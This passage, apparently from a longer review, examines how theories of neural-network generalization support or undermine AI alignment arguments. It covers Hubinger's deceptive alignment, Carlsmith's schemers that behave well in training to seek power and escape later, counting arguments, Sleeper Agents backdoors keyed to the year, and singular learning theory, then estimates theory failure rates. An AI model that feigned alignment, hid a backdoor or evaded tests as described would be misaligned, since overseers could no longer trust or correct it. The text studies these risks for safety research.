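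*Deep lifts* (2026), also from October, attributes generalization to the architecture. For any small network that fits the data, one can construct exponentially many larger networks that compute the same function. A learner can therefore generalize without a clever optimizer, because so many of the large networks that fit the data are copies of a simple one. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which researchers guessed weights at random until a network fitted its data. It is harder to reconcile with learning mechanics, since Simon and colleagues believe that theorists can explain a network's bias towards simple functions only by looking closely at how it trains. Both views could be partly right if the architecture makes simple functions common and training improves on what a random choice would give, as the advantage of networks that learn features suggests.

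## Alignment arguments that rest on theories of generalization

Several alignment arguments about future AI systems depend on why training tends to produce simple functions. Many networks can fit the same training data, and the inductive bias determines which one engineers get, so a theory of that bias also predicts what kind of system they will get. Four such arguments take a premise from research on generalization.

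### From double descent to learned optimizers

Some programs work by search. A chess program, for example, compares possible moves and picks the one that scores highest on an objective its programmers wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warned that training could produce a network that runs its own search, for an objective nobody wrote. Such a *learned optimizer* might pursue an objective that matches the intended one only on the training examples. It might also understand that it is in training and behave well so that training doesn't change its objective before it can act on it, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*.

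In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger connected double descent to this worry in four steps:

1. Double descent shows that networks do better once many functions fit the data and SGD can choose among them.
2. The inductive bias is therefore what makes modern networks work, and Hubinger takes it to be a bias towards functions that are simple and quick to compute.
3. A search procedure is a compact way to get good behaviour in many situations, so this bias favours learned optimizers. It also favours simple stand-ins over the intended objective.
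4. Theoretical work on idealized learners suggests that a strong enough preference for short programs or small circuits could favour deception too.

A follow-up post later that month claimed that among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler. Hubinger wanted to correct the belief that inductive bias will stop mattering as AI systems grow. In Bayesian statistics, enough data overwhelm almost any prior, but once a model fits all its data, any further improvement has to come from the bias. Hubinger acknowledged in a footnote that inferring simplicity from better generalization assumes that simplicity is what makes functions generalize.

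Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, did not believe that double descent was real until Nakkiran and colleagues published their experiments. But most of those experiments used wrong labels, and the networks were narrower than usual, so Shah thought the effect might not extend to ordinary practice. Shah was more critical of earlier work by Belkin and colleagues, who had started each network below the threshold from the finished weights of the next smaller one, and each network past it from scratch. At the threshold, reusing weights cut test accuracy from about 85 to about 80 percent, which made the peak in test error look larger.

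Shah's main objection was that powerful systems will be trained on too much data to fit it perfectly. Even the largest GPT-2 model underfitted its training text. Hubinger's claim about larger models covers only those with zero training error, so it would not apply to such systems.

Later evidence mostly supports Shah. Language models such as LLaMA2 have far fewer weights than training tokens, and double descent generally does not appear as such models grow. The premise is therefore restricted, in the sense used for the seven theories. It may still hold during fine-tuning, which uses comparatively few examples and is when much alignment training happens.

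Commenters on the follow-up post pointed out a separate weakness in the third step. "Simple" can mean smooth or short to describe, and a network can be one without being the other. Rounding a network's weights shortens its description without making it smoother, while a penalty on large weights makes it smoother without shortening its description. A search procedure is a short program because a loop repeats the same few lines, but a plain feed-forward network uses each weight only once per input, so it needs a new set of weights for every pass through the loop. Mingard's results on the parity function show the same difference, since parity takes one line of code but is hard for the model to learn. The objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because they run the same weights again for each new token, with their earlier tokens as input.

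The claim that inductive bias matters does not depend on double descent, since Zhang and colleagues had already found that networks able to memorize random labels generalize on true ones. Shah agreed with that claim, but thought that the case for learned optimizers should not depend on double descent either, since humans pursue their own goals although they too have more data than they could memorize. Without double descent, however, the argument loses its reason to expect the pressure towards simple functions, and so towards learned optimizers, to grow with model size.

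### Counting the ways to be a schemer

Four years later, Carlsmith (2023), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined deception at length in *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith defines a *schemer* as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He estimates about a 25 percent chance that a model would be a schemer if it were goal-directed, understood its own situation, were somewhat better than humans, and had been trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

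The *counting argument* starts from the premise that doing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power, because a model that does badly risks having its goals changed. If so, a great many goals would lead a model to scheme, while a model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. The strict form of the argument concludes that there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so SGD will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser form. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility that training produces one deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them.

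Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. There are more possible networks that overfit, so by this reasoning SGD should produce one of them.

They counted the functions for a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828. The network trained on 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right, and a function drawn at random from them would be right on about 0.005 percent of the other pairs. Yet networks learn to generalize on this task. Network size doesn't support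 the counting argument either, because wider networks can represent more functions that fail on new inputs but usually generalize at least as well as narrower ones.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of assigning every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If a falling die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would regularly balance on a corner. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

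Carlsmith answered with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, Chinese is a good guess. Now we learn that Bob also went out for entertainment in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting would have led us to guess a cinema, which is wrong, but this is little evidence about the restaurant. In the same way, the discovery that SGD avoids overfitting doesn't establish that it avoids schemers.

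Carlsmith thinks that using deep networks' generalization as evidence against scheming requires naming a property that generalizing networks have and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new inputs doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers.

The analogy works for the looser argument but not for the strict one, which counts functions and so has to assume that SGD picks among them roughly evenly. The addition example shows that it does not. The analogy also shows that the parody alone doesn't support Belrose and Pope's low estimate of the probability of schemers. Discrediting one reason to expect schemers does not make them improbable, so the estimate depends on their other arguments about inductive bias.

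### Functions or programs

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. In his view, a sound counting argument counts algorithms, and many different programs can compute the same function.

Suppose, as one commenter did, that a network is like a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A program that stores training examples of addition in a table might fill half the file, leaving 4 million bits that can take any value. A program that adds might fill one kilobyte, leaving 7,992,000 bits free. The files that add would then outnumber the files that memorize by a factor of 2^3,992,000, or about 10^1,200,000. Counting programs this way predicts that the network generalizes, which agrees with experiments in which researchers drew weights at random and got simple functions far more often than complicated ones.

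The parody therefore doesn't apply to an argument that counts programs, but such an argument no longer gives an easy answer about schemers. One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay sketched how it might still favour schemers. If part of a program states its goal, a program that pursues whatever goal the leftover random bits spell out needs fewer fixed bits than one that has to spell out "be helpful". If every program with a random goal also works out that good behaviour in training serves that goal, all of these programs pass training.

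The outcome then depends on small differences in complexity. Carlsmith points out that a schemer and a non-schemer both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so the schemer saves only the bits needed to connect its motivation to the right concept. If it saves 20 bits, there are about a million times as many schemers as non-schemers. But a schemer also has to reason from its goal to good behaviour and watch for chances to escape. If this takes 40 extra bits, there are instead about a million times as many non-schemers as schemers. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the savings, and so gives the simplicity argument little weight.

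Belrose and Pope reject the picture behind the sketch. They don't expect a network to have a place where a goal is stored and could be swapped for another, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separable parts. In their view, saying that an AI has a goal is a way of describing its behaviour. Critics of Hubinger added that SGD adjusts a fixed number of weights and does not search through programs of different lengths. They asked for a count based on a realistic prior for neural networks, such as the kernels that describe very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that little good formal analysis had been written up, and noted that it is hard to get from such a prior to a property like deception.

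A 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, uses a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand to explain why such disputes don't end. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. "Random" has no meaning here until we specify how the line is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

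A commenter replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds. The post's writer answered that only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Both sides accept that counting gives some evidence, but they disagree about how much it should count once we know something about the selection process.

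### The bias towards low frequencies

Belrose and Pope also offer a positive reason to doubt scheming. Networks are biased towards *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would instead have to behave well until it detected a subtle cue that it could escape, and then behave very differently.

The low-frequency bias is well documented, but the inference from it is weak because inputs that look almost the same can have very different internal representations in a network. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this switch in behavior, especially in larger models. This shows that a low-frequency bias doesn't stop a network from learning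 such a switch, but the researchers trained it in deliberately, so the study isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

The same kind of evidence that refuted the VC explanation also refutes the premise that SGD samples evenly from the functions that fit the training data. The premise that SGD prefers simple functions has good support in general, but nobody knows whether schemers are simple in the relevant sense. Carlsmith has two other arguments, about the path of training, that don't depend on either premise. A model might pick up a long-term goal early because it helps with the training tasks, and later come to understand its situation. Or turning a model into a schemer might be the easiest way for SGD to improve the model's score. These arguments describe how scheming could arise, but they don't give a probability, and Carlsmith's 25 percent is a personal judgement.

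### The same conclusion from opposite assumptions

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger tried to avoid betting on a single theory. A deceptive model and an aligned one behave identically in training, so only the inductive bias can decide between them, and Hubinger thought researchers understood that bias poorly. The talk therefore works through the question twice, under two opposed assumptions:

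- **High path dependence.** Training runs that start alike can end in very different models, depending on what each learns first. The fine-tuned copies of BERT, with their very different errors on unusual sentences, fit this picture. So does reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and identical set-ups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.
- **Low path dependence.** Similar training runs all end in about the same simple solution. Grokking is one piece of evidence, because the network eventually arrives at the exact rule whatever it did before. Another is the resemblance between SGD and random draws of weights in Mingard's work.

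Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and granted that the truth could lie in between.

In the talk, Hubinger also assumes that training will eventually be so demanding that a model must fully understand what its trainers want. The example is an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Hubinger argues that with enough such variety, a model will understand the intended goal but may still not share it.

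Three types of model would then do equally well. To illustrate them, Hubinger borrows an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther has studied it closely and follows it because he wants to do what it says. Blaise Pascal, who stands for the deceptive model, follows it because he expects a reward.

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many steps training needs to reach each type of model and how much each step improves performance. If a model with a crude goal comes to understand its training, its performance improves a great deal at once, because it then has a reason to do everything its trainers reward. To produce an aligned model, training has to correct the goal in small steps, each of which improves performance less than the last.

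Under low path dependence, the outcome depends on which type of model is simplest. Hubinger estimates this by counting the models of each type. Pascals, the deceptive type, are the most numerous because almost any long-term goal can motivate deception. According to a summary, *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, the deceptive type is favored under both high and low path dependence. It needs more computation, but Hubinger doubts that engineers could exploit this, because penalizing computation during training would yield less capable models. The summary describes the claims as somewhat speculative.

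Whether training depends on its path is still undecided. SGD stops matching random draws when networks learn features, as most useful networks do. Arguing both with and without path dependence is sensible, since the conclusion still holds if later evidence rules out either assumption. But this protects only against being wrong about path dependence. Hubinger and Carlsmith weigh much the same considerations, simpler goals against extra reasoning, but disagree about how large each is. Nobody has measured either, and learning whether training is path dependent would not resolve their disagreement.

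If we drop both assumptions, the only remaining point is that we can't tell a deceptive model from an aligned one by its behaviour in training. This is true by definition and doesn't make either type more likely.

### A simple wrong answer can beat a complicated right one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their argument on singular learning theory. They note that three current alignment methods, fine-tuning on chosen examples, training on human preferences and training on written principles, all work by changing the data that a model learns from. The data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the structures that form inside the network, and those structures determine its behaviour in new situations. Engineers directly control only the data, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires a theory of the later steps.

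The borrowed premise concerns the choice between two solutions. One does exactly what the trainers intended, which includes many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. The other is a shortcut that is right on nearly all the training examples. The shortcut has a higher loss but a lower learning coefficient. As in the earlier example of two competing solutions, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler one as long as

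n / ln n < (difference in learning coefficient) / (difference in average loss)

where n is the number of training examples. The learner can therefore end up misaligned even if the intended behaviour is the single best solution for the data.

As a made-up example, suppose the coefficients differ by 40, and the shortcut adds 5 to the loss whenever it gives the wrong answer. If the shortcut is wrong on one example in 100, the learner switches to the intended solution after about 7,100 examples. If it is wrong on one in 10,000, the learner needs about 1.1 million. Engineers could use a theory of this kind to work out how many examples of a rare situation they have to add, if they could estimate the coefficients.

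There is limited evidence that SGD prefers the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it does not necessarily do so. They cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues of Transformers trained on small regression problems. Training first approached a solution that worked on new problems and had a low estimated coefficient, then moved to one that had memorized the training problems and had a higher coefficient. This matches the predicted order, but in that case the simpler solution was the better one. Whether a preference for low coefficients helps or hurts depends on which solution has the lower coefficient, and Lau and colleagues had already built a model in which a random table has a lower coefficient than a simple rule.

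Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that a model could learn some real patterns too well. For example, text about the world contains ample evidence that people make poor decisions, and a highly capable AI that learned this could sideline human judgement without ever openly contradicting anyone.

They consider the objection that trial and error will be enough, since engineers built today's systems with almost no theory of generalization. They reply that engineers also built the first steam engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, engines killed people, and the British and French governments investigated. Making engines safe then took a deeper understanding of heat. They add that nuclear reactors could not run safely without nuclear physics. The comparison supports the need for some theory once systems operate far outside familiar conditions, but it is not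 evidence for this particular theory.

Neither the premise nor the theory has been settled. Without the premise, one can still say that networks with equal training performance can generalize differently, and that engineers would benefit from knowing why. But the argument would lose its specific mechanism and the formula for how much data would overcome that mechanism.

### Measuring how alignment training generalizes

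Researchers can also train a model and see what happens. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported experiments on older versions of Claude. They compared several kinds of training material:

The coin game shows that tests can mislead. Someone who tested the agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have judged its training a success.

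In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, some models wrote out their reasoning before answering. According to Hubinger, the deceptive reasoning survived safety training and became more deceptive after adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. A critic replied that reasoning researchers train into a model directly may respond to later training differently from reasoning a model develops in pursuit of its own goal. The experiments tested only the first kind, so applying the result to the second requires an account of how the two differ inside the network.

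None of the four arguments is precise enough to predict which training examples will make good behaviour carry over to new situations. Trials can show that one set of examples worked better than another, but we need to know why it did to predict which new examples will work or how many a model needs. In the coin game the fix was easy to find, because people could see which feature of the levels had misled the agent. For something as complicated as human values, engineers may not know which features of the examples to vary.

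Experiments on existing models also don't show how more capable ones will behave. Engineers can use scaling laws to predict a model's test loss from smaller models, and the μP rules to transfer learning rates, but they have no comparable rule for alignment. A researcher who measures good behaviour in one model and expects it in the next is making an assumption about generalization, stated or not.

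Deception is the hardest case, because a scheming model would pass any test that it recognized as a test. An aligned model and a competent schemer would therefore both show low rates of misbehaviour. Looking inside the network could in principle distinguish them. Interpretability researchers have found recognizable structure in large language models, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. They want interpretability to rest on a mathematical theory of how structure forms. Until such a theory exists, researchers have to judge from example models, such as those deliberately trained to deceive, whether a tool that finds known deception would also find deception that arose unintentionally.

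## How far past turnover predicts future turnover

A researcher who builds an alignment argument on a current theory of generalization needs to know how likely that theory is to fail. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether the failure of past theories is evidence against present ones. Statisticians study the related problem of how to reason when the right answer may not be among the candidates.

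### A probability for theories nobody has proposed

A Bayesian spreads probability over a list of hypotheses and shifts it as evidence comes in. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use the example of a food inspector to show what can go wrong when the list is incomplete. The inspector thinks each dish has a 1 percent chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she orders test positive. That result is 3.2 million times as likely in a careless kitchen, so if she considered only those two hypotheses, she would be almost certain the kitchen is careless. Instead, she suspects that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had given contamination a prior probability of 1 percent, its probability would now be about 98 percent.

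In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the remedy of adding a *catch-all hypothesis* to the list, meaning "none of the above" (Salmon 1990, *The Appraisal of Theories*). But nobody knows how much probability to give it. In a 1962 exchange between statisticians, quoted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Dennis Lindley proposed reserving a probability ε for hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. George Barnard replied that ε "may be anything up to 1", and that the choice of letter has an emotional significance.

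The catch-all also makes no definite predictions. Salmon points out that to calculate how likely a result is if every current theory is false, we would have to predict the future of science. Suppose theories A and B each start at 0.4 and the catch-all at 0.2, and an experiment gives a result that was 90 percent likely under A and 10 percent likely under B. A is now nine times as probable as B, whatever we assume about the catch-all. But A's probability rises to 0.9 if the result was impossible under the catch-all, and only to 0.62 if the result was 90 percent likely under it.

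Salmon therefore recommends comparing theories only with one another, so that the catch-all cancels out. This works for a theorist deciding which theory to pursue. But someone using theory A to predict how an AI system will behave needs to know how likely A is to be right, and comparing A with its rivals doesn't establish that.

Another proposal, by the philosopher John Earman, is to take the probability of each new theory out of the catch-all. Earman noticed that later theories would then start with lower and lower probabilities. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, it falls to about 0.003 after six new theories. A theorist who had followed this rule since the VC dimension appeared in 1971 would now be almost sure that the list was complete, even though six more families of theory have appeared since then. Letting each unexpected theory raise the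 probability of the catch-all seems more sensible. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* discusses this possibility.

### Two arguments from the history of science

The best-known argument for making the catch-all large is the *pessimistic induction*. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but that scientists now reject. They include the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid, and the theory that light travels through a medium called the ether. Siméon Denis Poisson, who rejected Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory, pointed out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Experiments then found the spot, but physicists later concluded that there is no ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central objects turned out to exist, one could find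 half a dozen whose objects did not. The induction is that if most successful theories of the past were false, today's are probably false too.

Some philosophers reply that only turnover in mature sciences should count as evidence. Laudan calls this unsatisfactory, because nineteenth-century physics was as mature as any science and still relied on the ether. The reply would not help deep learning theory, since its defenders describe it as a young science.

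The theories of generalization also differ from Laudan's examples, which had made successful predictions. The closest thing in deep learning to the bright spot that Fresnel's theory of light predicted is the μP rules, and they predict good training settings, not how well a network will generalize. Most of the seven theories had only persuaded experts to take them seriously. That is a lower standard, so a high failure rate among them is less surprising, and it is weaker evidence that a future theory that does make successful predictions will fail.

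The philosopher Kyle Stanford made the other argument in a 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. As Votsis explains in a review, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about equally well, and that other scientists later came up with and adopted. This *problem of unconceived alternatives* undermines arguments by elimination, in which researchers rule out rival theories until one is left, because these arguments work only if the right theory was among those considered.

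Sharpness did best among the generalization measures that Jiang and colleagues compared, but it later failed on vision transformers, so beating the other measures did not make it the right explanation.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts Stanford's argument into Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all must be at least as probable as that best theory. Even after evidence has eliminated every other known theory, the probability of the best one is

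P(best theory) / (P(best theory) + P(catch-all))

which cannot be more than about 1/2.

The same paper objects that Stanford's history shows only that people are bad at noticing existing alternatives, not that alternatives always exist. It suggests that if a field's theories stayed stable for a long time while researchers worked hard to find alternatives, that would be some evidence that its list of alternatives is complete. Deep learning theorists do work hard at this, but their theories have not been stable.

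### Estimating the failure rate

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a rough estimate from a small number of cases. Before seeing any cases, assume that every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k failures in N cases, the probability of each rate is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k), and the average rate is

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

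This is the ordinary failure rate after adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success.

All five settled theories failed as full explanations of why deep networks generalize, so the estimated chance that the next one will fail too is 6/7, or about 0.86. But no one has refuted the theorems behind any of the seven theories, and counting refuted theorems instead gives 1/9, or about 0.11. An intermediate count treats a theory as a failure only if its explanation is false for ordinary deep networks and does not hold in some narrower setting either. By that standard, the VC and norm explanations failed, while those based on flat minima, double descent and the tangent kernel hold in narrower settings. Two failures in five give 3/7, or about 0.43.

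An alignment framework can still hold if one of its premises fails. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that when a premise fails, the framework's conclusion fails half the time.

| What the premise claims | Failures | Chance that the next one fails | Chance that the framework's conclusion falls with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory fully explains why networks generalize | 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
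| The explanation holds in some restricted setting | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The theorem follows from its assumptions | 0 of 7 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The result depends mostly on what we count, so the right row depends on the alignment argument. Arguing that training will produce a certain kind of AI system because it favours simple functions requires explaining what "simple" means and why training favours such functions. That is close to a full explanation, so the first row applies. Arguing that fine-tuning changes a model's internal features very little only requires the tangent kernel theory to hold for fine-tuning, so the second row applies.

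The third row covers purely mathematical claims, such as that a Bayesian learner with known learning coefficients prefers a shortcut until it has seen a certain number of examples. Applying this result to a language model trained with SGD also requires the claim that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner, which the third row does not cover. Since alignment arguments are about real systems, the third row rarely applies to a whole argument. Its 0.11 is probably too high even for theorems, because it comes entirely from the one imaginary failure that Laplace's rule adds.

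### Few cases and a doubtful sample

Five cases are very few. Although all five failed, the reasoning behind Laplace's rule still gives a 5 percent chance that the true failure rate is below 61 percent.

The cases are also related. The VC dimension and the norm bounds both rely on uniform convergence, and the usual explanations of the tangent kernel and double descent both rely on linear models with small weights. If each pair counts as one case, there are three failures in three cases. The two undecided theories could still succeed or fail.

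| Change to the first count | Failures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 0.86 |
| Related theories merged | 3 of 3 | 0.80 |
| Both undecided theories succeed | 5 of 7 | 0.67 |
| Both undecided theories fail | 7 of 7 | 0.89 |

All of these estimates are at least two thirds, but their agreement is not a reason to trust their exact values. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach discusses how hard it is to decide what counts as one theory and which theories belong in the sample, and concludes that it makes little sense to state such inductions more precisely than with words like "most" and "some". For this record, "most" is a fair summary of the first count.

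How historians choose examples can also distort the result. Laudan chose theories because they had been successful and were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports that the philosopher Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 percent of the 40, had abandoned 15 percent and were debating 12 percent.

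People may remember the seven theories of generalization partly because some of them failed so publicly. But a successful full explanation would be more famous than any failure, and the field has none. The list would have to be missing five such successes for the first estimate to fall to one half. It also omits minor theories that nobody took up. Most of those presumably failed, so including them would probably raise the failure rate.

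### Failures on the way to an answer

If seven theories compete to be the full explanation of why deep networks generalize, at least six must fail, however good the research is. A run of failures therefore doesn't show that the search will never succeed, and it is only weak evidence against a candidate that passes tests the earlier ones failed.

The philosopher Peter Lewis made a related point about Laudan's argument, that successful false theories can outnumber successful true ones because there are so many more false theories. In the encyclopedia's example, only 1 theory in 50 is true, every true theory is successful, and 5 percent of false theories are successful too. Success then raises a theory's chance of being true from 2 percent to only about 30 percent.

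The Laplace estimate is therefore better treated as a starting point that evidence can change. By the first count, a new theory begins with a 1/7 (0.14) chance of being a full explanation. If it passes a test that a full explanation would always pass and any other theory would pass one time in ten, that chance rises to 0.63. Passing a second, independent test of this kind raises it to 0.94.

Two such tests already exist. The VC bound failed the test with random labels, and the spectral bound failed the test with larger training sets. A theory that passed both would not be typical of past theories. But theorists can now design theories to pass these tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

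### Forgotten theories

Stanford's argument is about theories that nobody had thought of, but much of what theorists turned to after the random-label experiment already existed. Non-uniform learning dates from 1988, Opper's work on double descent from 1995, PAC-Bayes bounds from 1999 and Watanabe's book from 2009. A thorough literature search in 2016 could have found both of the theories that are still undecided. It could not have found the tangent kernel or the limits in which wide networks learn features, which came later.

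This weakens Stanford's argument as applied to deep learning, since some of the probability in the catch-all belonged to theories that were already in print but overlooked. It doesn't lower the 0.86, because the same theories still failed. But it means that the eventual replacement for a current theory may already be in print, so researchers can check now whether an alignment framework's conclusion would hold under that replacement.

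### The weight of recent work

Fahrbach objects to the pessimistic induction mainly because its examples are too old. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. At least 95 percent of all scientific work therefore dates from after 1915, and at least 80 percent from after 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5 percent of that work. The most successful theories, such as evolution and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, have been stable for the last 50 to 80 years.

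The same calculation applies to deep learning theory. If the amount of work doubles at a steady rate, the share done after a given year is 1 − 1/2^n, where n is the number of doublings since then. If work on deep learning theory doubles every three years, which is a guess, it doubled about 2.3 times from 2019 to 2026, and about 80 percent of it came after 2019. The decisive tests in this record date from 2016 to 2019, so all five failures would belong to roughly the first fifth of the work.

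This doesn't justify optimism, because Fahrbach's argument also requires theories that stayed accepted as the work accumulated, and no full explanation of generalization has done that. Fahrbach defends only the most successful theories and grants that past turnover may predict future turnover in less successful fields, such as clinical research, where later studies contradicted 16 percent of a sample of 49 highly cited studies and found weaker effects for another 16 percent. A similar check of the most cited papers on generalization would be a better basis for estimating turnover than seven families of theory chosen because they had a serious following.

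The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Brad Wray's objection that scientists in 1950 could have used the same reasoning to defend the theories of 1890 to 1950, and that those theories did not survive. The encyclopedia answers that later scientists can have better evidence and so can be more justified in expecting their theories to last. In deep learning, experimenters now have better evidence because they can test a bound on thousands of networks, but so far it has mostly helped them reject theories.

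### The parts that survive

According to *selective realism*, a successful theory can be wrong overall but right in the parts that produced its successes, and later theories keep those parts. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although the ether did not. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall argued that later theories keep the mathematical structure of earlier ones. Stathis Psillos argued more broadly that they keep whatever assumptions the earlier theory needed to make its successful predictions.

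Stanford objects that this is too easy in hindsight. We use our present theory to decide both which parts of the old one were true and which parts made it successful, so the two naturally coincide. Stanford (2003) says that such defences win only "Pyrrhic victories". Psillos replies that one can often identify the useful parts without knowing the later theory. Before general relativity, physicists could calculate how much of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit Newton's law of gravity explained.

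The record on generalization partly supports Psillos. The bits that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted in 1997 still appear in PAC-Bayes bounds, but the claim that flat minima generalize better has survived only in restricted form. In the same year as the tangent kernel paper, Chizat and colleagues showed that the linear behaviour it described depends more on the scale of a network's output than on the network's width. They identified what was responsible for this behaviour before any successor theory existed, so hindsight does not explain their choice.

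The encyclopedia also describes a stricter test by the philosopher Peter Vickers. If a weaker assumption is enough to derive a theory's successful prediction, the success gives no reason to believe the stronger one. The μP rules clearly fall under this test, since a toy linear network is enough to derive them.

Selective realism can defend only theories that made successful predictions, so it does little to defend the VC explanation, which made wrong predictions about deep networks. It also gives little support to alignment arguments that use a theory's general picture of learning. The argument from double descent, for example, relied on the idea that larger models are simpler, but the parts of the theory that theorists can prove concern the variance and bias of linear models.

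### Rating a framework's premises

The failure rates differ so much between types of claim that a single probability for a whole framework would be misleading. A more useful procedure is to examine its premises one at a time:

1. List the premises, including unstated ones about what training does.
2. For each premise, decide whether it is a theorem, an observation, a theory that holds in a limited setting, or a full explanation of why networks generalize.
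3. Remove the premise and check how much of the conclusion is left. A score of 0 means that the conclusion stands, 1 that it falls, and 0.5 that it could go either way.
4. Try to reach the same conclusion from a rival theory, and then from observations alone.

Multiplying a premise's score from step 3 by the failure rate for that type of premise gives the chance that the conclusion fails because that premise does. If a framework depends on one full explanation with a score of 0.5, the chance is 0.43. With two such premises that fail independently, it is 1 − 0.57², or about 0.67, and with three it is about 0.81.

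Agreement between rival theories makes a conclusion only somewhat safer. Suppose a conclusion follows from either of two theories, each with a 1/7 chance of being the full explanation. The chance that neither is right is 5/7, so with the same score of 0.5 the conclusion falls with probability 0.36, compared with 0.43 when it follows from only one theory. Most of the risk comes from theories that are not on the list, which the catch-all was meant to represent.

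One way around this is to choose two assumptions that cover every possibility, as Hubinger nearly did by arguing from both high and low path dependence. But *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that lists often cover everything only by including something too vague to test. For example, the earth's rotation either fully explains the sun's apparent motion or doesn't, but "it doesn't" covers so many possibilities that it predicts nothing about the stars. Hubinger granted that there may be cases between high and low path dependence, and these raise the same difficulty because nobody has worked out what they imply about deception.

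A conclusion is safer if it follows from observations that any later theory would have to explain. For example, copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed had very different error rates on unusual sentences, which is a reason to test several training runs on unusual inputs, whatever the explanation turns out to be. But observations can apply less widely than they first appear to, as with double descent, so this advice is safest for models and training methods like those in the experiment.
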